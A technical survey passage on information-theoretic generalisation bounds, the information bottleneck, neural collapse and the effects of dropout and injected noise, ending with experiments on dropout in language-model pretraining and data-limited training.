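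The encoder's weights must hold enough information to recognise the dogs in the training set. Xu and Raginsky's bound implies that the weights must hold at least 30,000 nats about a training set of 60,000 examples for the average generalisation gap to reach 50 percentage points. I(X;Z) does not include this information, because it measures only how much information the finished encoder's output carries about its input.

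Some earlier theorems, including one by Vera and colleagues, do allow for a learned encoder. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found that these theorems contain a constant larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest possible input. The number of training examples the theorems require grows with the square of this constant. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's small problem with 4,096 equally likely patterns, that square is at least 16.8 million. The theorems therefore guarantee a small gap only when the training set is likely to contain every possible input many times.

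### A bound that combines both kinds of information

Kawaguchi and colleagues first considered an encoder fixed independently of the training data. They replaced the conjecture's exponential term, 2^I(X;Z), with a bound whose main term is √((I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n). Increasing the information from 10 to 20 bits multiplies the exponential term by 1,024, but raises the numerator inside the square root only from 11 to 21. The new bound also counts only superfluous information, which is what Z retains about X beyond what the label Y accounts for.

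The proof uses a set of typical representations that together have nearly all of the probability. Within a class, this set contains about 2^I(X;Z|Y) representations. Their contribution to the generalisation gap grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Other representations occur too rarely to contribute much when n is large.

"Large" can mean very large, because the main term leaves out factors that depend on the data and the network. In the example with 2⁹² rare values, ten billion training examples would reduce the main term to about 0.00001, but a classifier that memorised all of them would still have a gap of 0.005.

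When the network learns the encoder φ from the training set S, the main term becomes

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S))/n).

- I(X;Z|Y) is the superfluous information in the finished encoder's representation.
- I(φ;S) is what the encoder reveals about the training set. It depends on how the encoder would vary if training started from different data.
- n is the number of training examples. Quadrupling it halves the main term if the information stays the same.

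The second term, I(φ;S), rules out the counterexample because an encoder that memorises the training images has almost no superfluous information but a very large I(φ;S). If the encoder comes from pretraining on unrelated data, I(φ;S) is zero, and only the layers trained afterwards can overfit to S.

The theorem holds for every layer, so the lowest bound from any layer can serve as the guarantee. Deeper layers usually carry less superfluous information, but their encoders include more trained weights. Suppose the superfluous information and the information in the encoder's weights are 500 and 100 bits after two layers, 50 and 400 after four, and 10 and 1,190 after six. With 60,000 examples, the main term is 0.10, 0.087 and 0.14, so the fourth layer gives the best bound. At the output, the encoder is the whole network and the bound contains only the information in its weights, much like Xu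 and Raginsky's bound.

Kawaguchi and colleagues state that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control the generalisation gap, "although it is not the only or necessary way". For example, a network with random, untrained weights has an average gap of zero, however much information its layers carry, because it has learned nothing from the training set. A bottleneck is sufficient only if the information in the encoder is also small.

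The theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. If the information is infinite, the bound can use binned activations instead, with an extra term for how much binning changes the loss. Wider bins lower the information but raise this extra term, which removes the earlier problem that a researcher could obtain almost any amount of compression by choosing the bins. Noise that stays on at test time also adds a term to the full formula, for the randomness left in Z once the input is known.

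### Does the combined measure predict the gap?

Kawaguchi and colleagues first trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes. The second-to-last layer was noisy, and training held an estimate of I(X;Z) at about half its unconstrained value. The networks still differed in their generalisation gap. A second estimate of I(X;Z) had a correlation of 0.37 with the gap in loss, and the corresponding estimate of I(X;Z|Y) had one of 0.38. Adding the information in the encoder, after adjusting its scale, raised this slightly to 0.41, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

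They also trained 540 convolutional networks, each on 15,000 small photographs. The networks differed in architecture, weight decay, batch size, training images and random seed. The researchers did not limit information during training, and added noise to the activations only to estimate I(X;Z). To estimate the information in the weights, they used normal distributions to approximate the distribution of weights that training produces.

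The table gives correlations with the gap in loss. The linear correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line. The rank correlation is 1 if the measure puts the networks in order of their gap.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), mean over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;Z), lowest layer value | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.29 | 0.54 |
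| I(X;Z\|Y) plus encoder information, lowest layer value | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The combined measure was the best on both counts. It was clearly ahead on linear correlation, but the mean of I(X;Z) ranked the networks almost as well. Taking the lowest value over the layers, as the theorem does, was important, because averaging the combined measure over the layers gave a linear correlation of only 0.28.

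These correlations do not show that reducing information would reduce the gap, since weight decay or architecture could affect both. In a further experiment on small networks, adding a bottleneck penalty to the loss made I(X;Z) a worse predictor of the gap. None of the experiments compared training with and without dropout.

### How much a dropout layer can shrink the bound

He, Yu and Goldfeld, in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, put the noise directly into the guarantee. They start from a version of Xu and Raginsky's bound for single training examples. For example i, with input Xᵢ and label Yᵢ, the information in the weights splits into two parts:

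I(Xᵢ,Yᵢ;W) = I(Xᵢ;W|Yᵢ) + I(Yᵢ;W).

Given the network's weights, a training image has a different distribution from a new image with the same label, which makes overfitting possible. Passing both images through the same noisy layer makes them harder to tell apart. The layer's contraction coefficient is the largest fraction of the difference between their distributions, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, that can remain afterwards. It is 1 for a layer without noise.

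For a single unit with dropout probability δ, the coefficient is 1−δ, the chance that the unit survives. For d units with independent masks, He, Yu and Goldfeld proved that it is exactly

1 − δᵈ.

Here δᵈ is the chance that dropout removes the whole layer. The coefficient describes the worst case, in which any single unit that dropout leaves in place is enough to distinguish the two inputs, as in the earlier example of ten units that all copy the same bit.

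The coefficients of successive layers multiply. If η is their product, the average gap is at most

(1/n) Σᵢ √(2σ² [η I(Xᵢ;W|Yᵢ) + I(Yᵢ;W)]).

At δ = 0.5, a layer of two units has a coefficient of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the coefficients of three such layers multiply to 0.42. A layer of 512 units has a coefficient of 1 − 2⁻⁵¹², which equals 1 to more than 150 decimal places, so even ten such layers would make no practical difference to the bound. Lowering the coefficient of a 512-unit layer to 0.5 would require a δ of about 0.9986, which leaves an average of 0.7 units active.

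He, Yu and Goldfeld say the product shrinks roughly exponentially with depth, but their calculation replaces δᵈ with 1 − d(1−δ), which is accurate only when dropout removes nearly every unit. At δ = 0.5 and d = 512, the approximation gives a probability of −255. DropConnect drops individual weights instead of units, so the exponent is the number of weights and their limit on the coefficient is even closer to 1.

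Dropout may still be useful in wide layers despite this result, because a particular network may lose much more information than in the worst case, and dropout may also reduce I(Xᵢ;W|Yᵢ) by changing what the weights learn. The paper's argument for such a reduction with dropout on the input considers only one mask per training image, whereas ordinary training uses a new mask on each pass. After 100 passes at δ = 0.5, the chance that a given pixel was dropped every time is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

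### The same calculation for additive noise

Adding normal noise of standard deviation s turns each input into a normal distribution of outputs. If the distributions for two inputs have centres a distance D apart, the total variation distance between them is 1 − 2Q(D/(2s)), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The contraction coefficient is at most the largest total variation distance between the output distributions of any two inputs.

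For d units with outputs between 0 and 1, He, Yu and Goldfeld obtain a limit of

1 − 2Q(√(2d)/(2s)).

With s = 1, this is 0.683 for two units and 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻⁵⁷ for 512. Lowering it to 0.75 with 512 units would require noise with a standard deviation of about 14, although the outputs vary by at most 1.

The paper also applies this formula to tanh, but the proof uses the inequality (a−b)² ≤ a² + b², which fails when a and b have opposite signs. With the full range from −1 to 1, the same argument gives a limit of 0.843 for two tanh units instead of 0.683. ReLU outputs have no upper bound, so the theorem does not apply to them.

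### The label term and testing without noise

Noise does not shrink I(Yᵢ;W), because the label enters the loss without passing through the network. With ten classes, this term can be as large as 2.3 nats. At that size, the bound for the error rate would be above 1 even if the noise removed all information about the images. In practice the term may be far smaller, since the weights contain little information about the label of example i when its image is unknown. The term is zero in the paper's worked example with two classes.

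A more important restriction is that, in the proof, both the training and the test images pass through the noisy layers, so the theorem covers a network that keeps dropout on at test time. Without noise, every contraction coefficient is 1, and only the original bound for single examples remains. Noise during training can still lower that bound through its effect on the weights, but the theorem does not give the size of that reduction.

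He, Yu and Goldfeld's result favouring narrow layers also needs careful interpretation. In a numerical example with weights limited to a finite set of values, adding a hidden layer lowered the bound most when the layer had a single unit. They attribute this to their worst-case estimate of the information in the weights. A one-unit layer may also make the training error much higher, which a bound on the generalisation gap does not measure.

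Another bound by He, Yu and Goldfeld works without noise and uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The generalisation gap is small if, at some layer, the representations of training and new examples have nearly the same distribution and later layers do not stretch the remaining differences too much. They call the layer with the lowest bound the generalisation funnel. This bound depends on the positions of the activations, which do not affect mutual information in a noise-free network.

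### McAllester's bound for dropout

PAC-Bayes theory gives dropout a benefit that does not disappear in wide layers. It compares two probability distributions over weights: a prior π, chosen without looking at the data, and a posterior ρ, which may depend on the data. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, use a version in which, with probability at least 1−q, the average gap for weights drawn from ρ is at most

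2σ √((D(ρ‖π) + ln(3/q))/n).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ρ‖π) takes the place of I(S;W).

McAllester's *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) applied PAC-Bayesian theory to dropout. In a 2014 talk on VideoLectures, *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Dropouts*, he explains that dropout multiplies the bound's penalty on squared weights by 1−δ.

A simple construction produces this factor. Let the prior drop each weight with probability δ and draw the survivors from N(0, 1). Let the posterior use the same dropout probability but draw each surviving weight from N(wⱼ, 1), where wⱼ is its trained value. A dropped weight is zero under both distributions and adds nothing to the divergence. A surviving weight adds ½wⱼ². On average, the divergence is therefore

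(1−δ) · ½ Σⱼ wⱼ².

If ½ Σⱼ wⱼ² is 1,000 nats, dropout with δ = 0.5 reduces the divergence to 500. With 60,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and q = 0.05, the bound on the gap falls from 12.9 to 9.2 percentage points. The factor 1−δ is the average share of weights that survive, so it is the same for 2 units as for 512, whereas the contraction coefficient depends on the chance that none survive.

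Raising δ lowers the bound on the gap but usually raises the training error, which in this guarantee is the average over the random networks. The trained weights may also become larger. Like the contraction theorem, the guarantee does not cover a network tested without noise.

McAllester's tutorial also contains a bound based on how much the trained predictor varies between training sets. He writes that this bound favours methods such as bagging and "may ultimately provide a more meaningful analysis of dropouts". If so, the theory would be closer to the averaging view than to the information view.

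### When information in the weights is too strict a measure

A learning method can generalise well even if its weights hold infinite information about the training set. Suppose it estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by averaging 1,000 numbers. The average depends on every digit of the data, so I(S;W) is infinite, yet the expected squared error is only 0.002 higher on new data than on the training data. In this case, adding normal noise with variance 0.001 to the average lowers the information to 0.35 nats and raises the expected squared error by only 0.001.

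For gradient descent in general, this remedy can fail. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) studies convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. It assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region and that the loss has limited steepness. On these problems, gradient descent with a small enough step size and enough steps comes within order 1/√n of the lowest possible error on new data. The standard proof uses stability, meaning that replacing one training example changes the result only slightly.

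Haghifam and colleagues constructed problems in which bounds based on I(S;W), PAC-Bayes and conditional mutual information all fail to establish this rate. Conditional mutual information pairs each training example with an unused one and measures how much the weights reveal about which of the two was used in training. It is at most one bit per pair, and bounds based on it give the best possible rates for some classification problems, but it is still too large here. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help, because noise strong enough to reduce the information sufficiently also raises the loss too much.

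These are worst-case convex problems, so they do not rule out useful bounds for particular neural networks. Haghifam and colleagues point to such bounds for Langevin training, which adds normal noise to every weight update. On modern image data sets, these bounds are below 100%. However, the researchers say that their results cast doubt on analysing deep learning by adding noise only at the end of training.

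Dupuis and colleagues extended the methods developed for Langevin training to any training procedure in which each step depends only on the current weights, the data and fresh randomness. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent fits this description, with or without dropout's random masks. Their bound adds up how much each training step differs from a step of a reference process that never sees the data. Under suitable conditions, the contribution of early steps fades exponentially, so the bound need not keep growing as training continues. The results apply to a version of training with a random number of steps.

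## Do networks that keep less information do better?

Two large experiments from 2026 tested whether trained networks whose layers carry less information do better on new data, a question that bounds on the generalisation gap do not answer. Less information went with higher accuracy in some cases and lower accuracy in others, depending on the network, the data and what the researchers varied.

### About 500 networks with injected noise

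In 2026, Adilova and colleagues trained about 500 networks in eight setups. The architectures ranged from fully connected networks to a small transformer, and the five data sets contained images or news articles.

Four setups used Fischer's conditional bottleneck, in which the network learns how much additive noise to give each input. The loss was a bound on the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y) plus β times the cross-entropy, with β between 2 and 1,000. A larger β therefore gives predicting the labels more weight relative to cutting information.

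The other four setups used Gaussian dropout with a fixed variance between 0.3 and 0.6. Training was stable only within a narrow range of noise, so Adilova and colleagues varied the clustering instead of the noise. They added a term to the loss that encouraged or discouraged tight clusters, with a strength, λ, that ranged from −50 to 50.

They measured clustering with a statistic from research on neural collapse:

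NC = 1/(c(c−1)) · Σ (Vᵢ + Vⱼ)/‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖².

The sum runs over all pairs of the c classes, μᵢ is the mean representation of class i, and Vᵢ is the average squared distance from that mean. A low NC means tight, well-separated clusters.

In the cats and dogs example, one noise-free unit outputs 1 and 2 for the cats and 3 and 4 for the dogs. Each class has V = 0.25 and the means are 2 apart, so NC is ½ × 0.5/4 = 0.0625. A second noise-free unit outputs 1.00 and 1.01 for the cats and 4.00 and 4.01 for the dogs. Its NC is only about 0.000003, although both units carry 2 bits. Noise counts towards the variance, so adding noise of variance 1 to the second unit raises its NC to 0.11.

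### How noise can lower information and loosen clusters

The toy model from the first section shows how information and clustering can come apart. Let s² be the variance of the noise-free encodings around their class centre and σ² the variance of the added noise, both per unit. With two units, the superfluous information is

I(X;Z|Y) = ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats.

Suppose there are two classes with centres 2 apart:

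| Scatter s² | Noise σ² | Superfluous information (nats) | NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Adding noise and reducing scatter both cut the information to 0.01 nats, but NC is a hundred times higher with the added noise than with the reduced scatter. Low information therefore goes with loose clusters if researchers mainly vary the noise, and with tight clusters if they keep the noise fixed and the encodings move closer together.

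There is also a reason to expect better accuracy when the noise is fixed. Sakamoto and Sato proved that the within-class variance V, which limits superfluous information in their theorem, also limits the error on new data. For two classes whose means lie a distance m from the decision boundary, on the correct side, the error is at most 1/(1 + m²/V). With m = 0.3 and V = 0.01, this bound is 10%, and halving V lowers it to 5.3%. The bound depends on the variance for new data, so tight clusters in the training data alone don't guarantee a low error.

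### Tight clusters went with more information

Adilova and colleagues ranked the networks within each setup, pooled the ranks and calculated these correlations:

| Quantities compared | Additive noise, training data | Additive noise, test data | Dropout, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and NC | −0.75 | −0.83 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy and information | 0.59 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy and NC | −0.89 | −0.88 | −0.05 |

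A low NC means tight clusters, so the first row shows that networks with tighter clusters tended to carry more information. Goldfeld and colleagues had seen the opposite during training, when the amount of noise was fixed and information fell as clusters tightened. The toy model explains the difference for learned additive noise, because the network can reduce the information it carries by making the representation noisier.

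This explanation does not apply directly to dropout, where the variance of the multiplier was fixed. But multiplicative noise grows with the activations, so a network can still change the amount of noise relative to the distances between classes.

With additive noise, networks that kept less information were less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that less information is always better, but not against limiting information moderately. According to Adilova and colleagues, raising β mostly moved the networks from underfitting, where they predicted even the training labels poorly, towards a good fit. At low β, the information penalty was so strong relative to the cross-entropy that poor accuracy is unsurprising.

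The dropout figures depend on a less reliable estimate of information. Adilova and colleagues fitted separate models to the distribution of Z and to its distribution given the input, then subtracted the second estimated entropy from the first. A poor fit makes an entropy estimate too high. If the true entropies were 300 and 100 nats and the fits overestimated them by 5 and 40, the estimated information would be 165 nats instead of 200. The researchers expect the information estimates to be too low, since the distribution given the input is harder to fit, but the method does not guarantee this. These errors can also change the ranking if some networks are harder to fit than others.

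In one setup, an alternative estimator gave similar results apart from two outliers, while another barely converged. The relation between information and clustering was also weaker on test data. In a slightly different set of dropout runs, the correlation was −0.52 on training data and −0.28 on test data.

### Measuring information without injected noise

With binary activations, I(X;Z) is finite even without noise. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. Without noise, the input determines the representation, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(Z), which is at most one bit per unit. To make the networks trainable, they treated the jump from 0 to 1 as a straight line near the threshold during backpropagation.

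They estimated the entropy by counting how often the layer produced each pattern of zeros and ones on the test images. A layer of D units has 2ᴰ possible patterns. With too many units, the estimate approaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of images (13.3 bits for 10,000 images), which is also the ceiling for a binned estimate.

The estimate becomes unreliable well before it reaches the ceiling, because the sample misses many rare patterns. For k possible patterns, the method needs on the order of k²/(log₂ k)² samples. Ten units have 1,024 possible patterns, so they need 1,024²/10², or about 10,500 samples. Eleven units need about 35,000, and 20 units need 2.7 billion. A test set of 10,000 images is enough for only about ten units, so Nothnagel and Geiger measured only narrow layers, though some of their networks had much wider layers elsewhere.

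This also limits what we can learn from Lorenzen and colleagues' exact calculations for quantised networks. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations has 2⁶⁴ possible activation patterns, and Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that reliable results for such a layer would take about 10³⁵ samples. A calculation can be exact for one set of images and still be a poor estimate of the information the layer carries about images in general.

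### Compression was common, but its link with accuracy varied

Nothnagel and Geiger trained each network for 3,000 passes through the data. They measured compression as the percentage by which a layer's information fell from its peak to its average over the last 50 passes. A layer that peaked at 8 bits and averaged 6 over the last 50 passes would score 25%. The large majority of experiments scored at least 25%.

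They call this late-stage compression, but the score does not show when the information fell. In the examples they plot, the information was highest after the first pass, probably because random starting weights already produce many different binary patterns. In one network for handwritten digits, most of the fall happened in the first hundred passes. The layer ended with slightly more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify ten classes, which suggests about one pattern per class. The network reached 96.8% accuracy.

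Across architectures and data sets, however, the rank correlation between information and accuracy at the end of training ran from −0.76 to 0.86. A positive correlation means that networks with less information did worse. Some of the results for the last hidden layer were:

| Data | Network | What varied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected, with a first layer of 1,024 units | Weight decay | −0.76 |
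| Small photographs | LeNet5 | Weight decay | −0.64 |
| Clothing | LeNet5 | Weight decay | −0.29 |
| Handwritten digits | Small fully connected | Weight decay | 0.38 |
| Clothing | Small fully connected | Weight decay | 0.77 |
| Clothing | Fully connected, with a narrow layer | Width of the narrow layer | 0.86 |

Of the 19 correlations they report, 12 were positive and 7 negative.

The width of the narrow layer, which had between 2 and 10 units, explains the highest correlation, 0.86. Two binary units have only four possible patterns, too few to separate ten classes, so making the layer that narrow necessarily removes information about the label. But among the networks that differed only in weight decay and random seed, the correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.77.

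In some of these experiments, accuracy first rose and then fell as weight decay increased. If information changes steadily over the same range, less information goes with better accuracy on one side of the peak and worse accuracy on the other. The sign of the overall correlation then depends partly on which weight decay values the researchers chose.

### Losing irrelevant information or losing the label

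Both research groups explain the mixed results by pointing out that a layer can lose details that do not matter for the task or information about the label.

Suppose a layer carries 8 bits of information about the input, and the class can be determined exactly from the layer's output. With ten equally likely classes, 3.3 of those bits are about the label and 4.7 are superfluous. If the total falls to 6 bits, the layer could keep all 3.3 bits about the label or lose 2 of them. I(X;Z) is the same in both cases, but only the second loss limits how accurate the network can be. The information view predicts a benefit only from losing superfluous bits, so a correlation between I(X;Z) and accuracy is a weak test of it.

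Networks with little spare capacity may also lose information they still need for later calculations. In *Compression Through Time*, Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026) studied this in LSTM networks with binary activations. These networks must remember earlier parts of a sequence, and with ten units per layer they had little memory to spare. Kopp and colleagues compared each network's information, averaged over all time steps, with its test accuracy. Across four data sets and two network depths, all eight correlations were positive, from 0.03 to 0.45, and five were statistically significant.

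They also changed the compression directly by adding an input that marked the end of the sequence. On artificial sequences of 150 steps, networks without the marker carried about 3.5 bits at both step 140 and step 150. Networks with a marker on the last ten steps carried 5.3 bits at step 140 and 2.5 at step 150. The marker apparently let the networks keep information while they needed it and discard it afterwards. Networks with the marker also learned the task in about 59 passes, compared with 97 for those without it, although the times varied widely between runs.

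On real data, the marker did not reliably improve accuracy. For single-layer networks, it raised accuracy slightly on handwritten strokes and electrical devices but lowered it from 82.3% to 81.1% on satellite data. The marker may also have helped in ways unrelated to compression, by letting the network use its units differently at the last step. Kopp and colleagues suggest that compression could still help larger networks with spare capacity, but they did not test any.

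### Is generalisation a common cause?

Adilova and colleagues also suggest that how well a network generalises may influence both its information and its clustering, which would offer another explanation for their results. The correlation between information and NC was −0.54 in the set of dropout networks they describe as underfitting, 0.27 in the set they describe as normal and 0.37 in the set they describe as overfitting. However, the comparison does not isolate generalisation, because one set used a different architecture and different data from the other two.

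If generalisation were the common cause, the correlation should disappear among networks that generalise equally well. A partial correlation estimates this by removing the part that a third quantity accounts for. Applied to the published figures, the standard formula gives:

| Networks | Correlation of information and NC | After adjusting for |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise, test data | −0.83 | −0.56 (test accuracy) |
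| Dropout, test data | −0.28 | −0.27 (test accuracy) |
| Dropout, training data | −0.52 | −0.53 (generalisation gap) |

Accuracy accounts for part of the correlation in networks with additive noise and almost none of it in networks with dropout. Adjusting for accuracy does not rule the suggestion out, because the adjustment would miss a relationship that rises and then falls, as it might between underfitting and overfitting.

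The settings the researchers varied explain much more. With additive noise, the rank correlation between β and NC on training data was −0.99, and adjusting for β reduces the correlation between information and NC from −0.75 to about zero. With dropout, adjusting for λ reduces that correlation from −0.46 to about zero. NC follows these settings so closely that the experiments cannot separate the effect of clustering from the settings' other effects. Still, the settings are a simpler common cause than generalisation, which results from training.

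Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested the role of clustering by pushing some networks towards tight clusters and preventing others from forming them. On small photographs, the networks without tight clusters did as well on new data as the others. They also studied grokking, or delayed generalisation, in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, and found that the clusters began to tighten while the network was still memorising the training examples.

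Flatness, a different property, changed at about the time the network began to generalise. A network is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely change the loss. When Han and colleagues penalised flatness, generalisation came later. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, complete clustering leads to flatness. Flatness might therefore explain why clustering often accompanies good accuracy even though clustering is not necessary for it. The interventions targeted clustering and flatness, so they do not show what would happen if researchers reduced a layer's information directly.

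### A smaller gap does not mean higher accuracy

The mixed results for accuracy are compatible with Kawaguchi and colleagues' finding that networks with less information had smaller generalisation gaps. A network that underfits can lose information about the label and do badly on training and test data alike, which gives it low accuracy and a small gap.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Kawaguchi and colleagues' 540 convolutional networks, the average I(X;Z) had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the gap in classification error and 0.85 with the gap in loss. In Adilova and colleagues' dropout networks, the correlation between information and the gap in accuracy was only 0.11.

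Yang and colleagues propose a measure that avoids estimating mutual information. They divide the training data into 40 blocks and train the network on a growing number of them. Before adding each block, they calculate the network's cross-entropy on that block's labels. They add up these losses and subtract the final network's loss on all the training data. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.88 with both gaps.

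The strong correlation comes partly from how the measure is defined. Each block is new data when the network predicts its labels, so the measure compares losses on new and familiar examples, much as the generalisation gap does. The measure is useful for predicting the gap without a separate test set, but the correlation does not show that discarding information in hidden layers makes networks generalise. The measure also avoids the long computation that estimating the information measures can take. When Yang and colleagues tried to estimate them for 99 networks on a data set with 100 classes, the calculation did not finish within 48 hours.

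### How much of its input can be recovered from a layer?

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured what layers discard in much larger image classifiers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many small patches of its input. The researchers recorded one patch per image from 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output. They tested the decoder on 8,000 other images. Their score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers, so 1 means perfect reconstruction.

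They tested nine networks trained on photographs from 1,000 classes. In layers that combine neighbouring positions, the score usually fell with depth. In seven of the networks, it fell from about 1 in the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. Each score concerns only the input to its own layer, so these final scores do not mean that 10% to 40% of the original photograph survived.

The shape of the layer explained much of the information loss. Less of a layer's input can be recovered when the input varies in many directions and the layer has few outputs. In four layers of the same size in one network, scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.85, and the layer whose input varied in the fewest directions scored highest.

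To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and fitted a new decoder. They compared 13 networks, including four more trained on smaller photographs. In ten, the trained weights gave a lower average score, but usually only slightly. The average differences ranged from −0.103 to 0.039, and four were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which they consider too small to interpret. By this measure, random layers discard nearly as much of their input as trained ones, so a loss of detail from layer to layer does not by itself show useful learning.

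The score differs from mutual information because it gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, while mutual information also counts small variations that stand out from the noise. In a simplified model where they could calculate both exactly, Spiridonov and colleagues found layers whose trained weights carried less information than random weights but gave better reconstructions. The wider decoders they tried also recovered more from the narrowest layers, so the linear scores understate what those layers retain. The researchers did not compare the scores with accuracy, so their results don't show whether the networks that discard more do better.

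## When noise helps and when it hurts

The four views differ on when noise should help. Three of them predict a benefit when a network trains on a small data set many times over. On the averaging view, the thinned networks overfit in different ways and their errors partly cancel. On the penalty view, the noise discourages weights that only help fit the training examples, so a fixed penalty of the right kind and strength should work about as well. On the information view, noise hides the details that would identify individual examples. On the clustering view, noise only makes clustering measurable, so it should make no difference in any setting.

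If a network sees each example only once, there is almost no generalisation gap to close, because every example is new when it arrives. Noise that acts as a penalty then pulls the weights away from the best solution, and noise that limits information mostly removes useful information. The effect of dropout is less clear when it is viewed as averaging, because averaging can reduce errors even without overfitting, but each thinned network has fewer units.

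Noisy labels are a reason to inject more noise according to every view except the clustering view, so they do little to distinguish the other three views. But they complicate the case of training in a single pass over the data, where dropout helped in Mori and Mignacco's model because it kept units from learning the same label errors. Language models resemble this case because the next word of a text is often unpredictable.

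### One pass through the data

Language-model pretraining usually makes a single pass over a very large collection of text, and developers have gradually stopped using dropout for it. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were trained with δ = 0.1, while the developers of LLaMA do not report using any. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether leaving it out is right.

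They trained BERT models, which fill in masked words, on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with δ = 0 or 0.1. They also trained Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and δ = 0 or 0.3. The models without dropout did better on every measure of ability:

- Both types had a lower loss on held-out text.
- The Pythia models more often gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.
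- After fine-tuning, the BERT models answered questions about a passage more accurately.
- The BERT models were also marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

Fine-tuning repeated its data two or three times and used dropout for all of the BERT models, so the last two comparisons concern only dropout in pretraining.

In a further test with the larger Pythia model, dropout did less harm at δ = 0.15 than at δ = 0.3. The models with dropout also learned more slowly, and Liu and colleagues kept the other training settings the same. Part of the harm may therefore be a delay that longer training would reduce.

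These results fit the penalty and information views and are compatible with the averaging view. They are evidence against the simplest version of the clustering view, under which dropout should do no harm either. They also suggest that the benefit in Mori and Mignacco's model does not extend to ordinary pretraining, perhaps because a suitable learning rate already limits the effect of noisy labels.

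### Does dropout make copies of facts?

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change facts stored in the BERT models. They shuffled the answers within each type of fact, so that the capital of France might become Rome, and checked whether an edited model gave the new answer to phrasings it had not seen during editing.

The editing method MEND trains a small extra network to turn an ordinary gradient into a weight change that alters the chosen fact and leaves others alone. Given enough pretraining, it succeeded significantly more often in models trained without dropout than in models trained with it. ReFT, which changes the hidden activations instead of the weights, worked about equally well in both kinds of model.

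Liu and colleagues hypothesise that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, because the network cannot rely on any particular combination of units. This is the same redundancy as in the earlier example, where ten units hold the same bit and dropout almost never removes them all. Editing only one of the ten copies would leave the old answer in the other nine.

Copies also reduce how much distinct information a layer can hold. A layer of 100 on-off units can hold 100 separate bits, but only 10 if it stores each bit ten times. This could explain why dropout hurts when a model has a huge amount of training text and no need to guard against memorising it. However, nobody counted the copies, and the difference in editing could have other causes. The hypothesis fits both the averaging view, in which units learn to be useful independently, and the coding argument that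 redundancy protects information from dropout.

### Switching dropout off early

*Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) proposes early dropout for networks that have trouble fitting even their training data. Early dropout uses dropout from the start of training and switches it off after a certain step. The paper reports that this lowers the final training loss and improves accuracy. Late dropout, which starts after a certain step, is meant for networks that overfit.

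The paper counts a network as overfitting if standard dropout improves its performance on new data, and as underfitting if dropout worsens it. The rule is workable for choosing between the two methods, but it cannot be used to predict whether dropout will help, because applying the rule requires trying dropout first.

If dropout is used only early in training, its penalty ends when the noise does, so any benefit cannot come from a penalty on the final weights. The benefit would have to come from the path the weights took early in training, which is closer to the implicit effect that Wei and colleagues separated from the penalty.

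Liu and colleagues trained Pythia models with early dropout, turning it off after 35% of training. These models did worse on held-out text and on grammar than models trained without dropout. They tested only one cutoff, so a shorter period of dropout might have done better. The result is consistent with Mignacco and Mori's calculation for single-pass training, in which the best schedule starts without dropout and adds it later.

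### Repeating limited text

When text is scarce, dropout helps language models again. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, the model's loss on held-out text began to rise after about 28 passes. They compared it with a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after a random share of the tokens is masked, and with versions of the ordinary model regularised in two other ways. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of language understanding and common sense.

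| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 46.83 |
| Diffusion model | 48.08 |
| Ordinary model, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Ordinary model, dropout with δ = 0.1 in the feed-forward layers | 51.30 |

The location and amount of dropout mattered. In the feed-forward layers, dropout of δ = 0.3 also worked well, but δ = 0.5 was too much. In the attention layers, δ = 0.1 stopped the held-out loss from rising but did not significantly improve accuracy.

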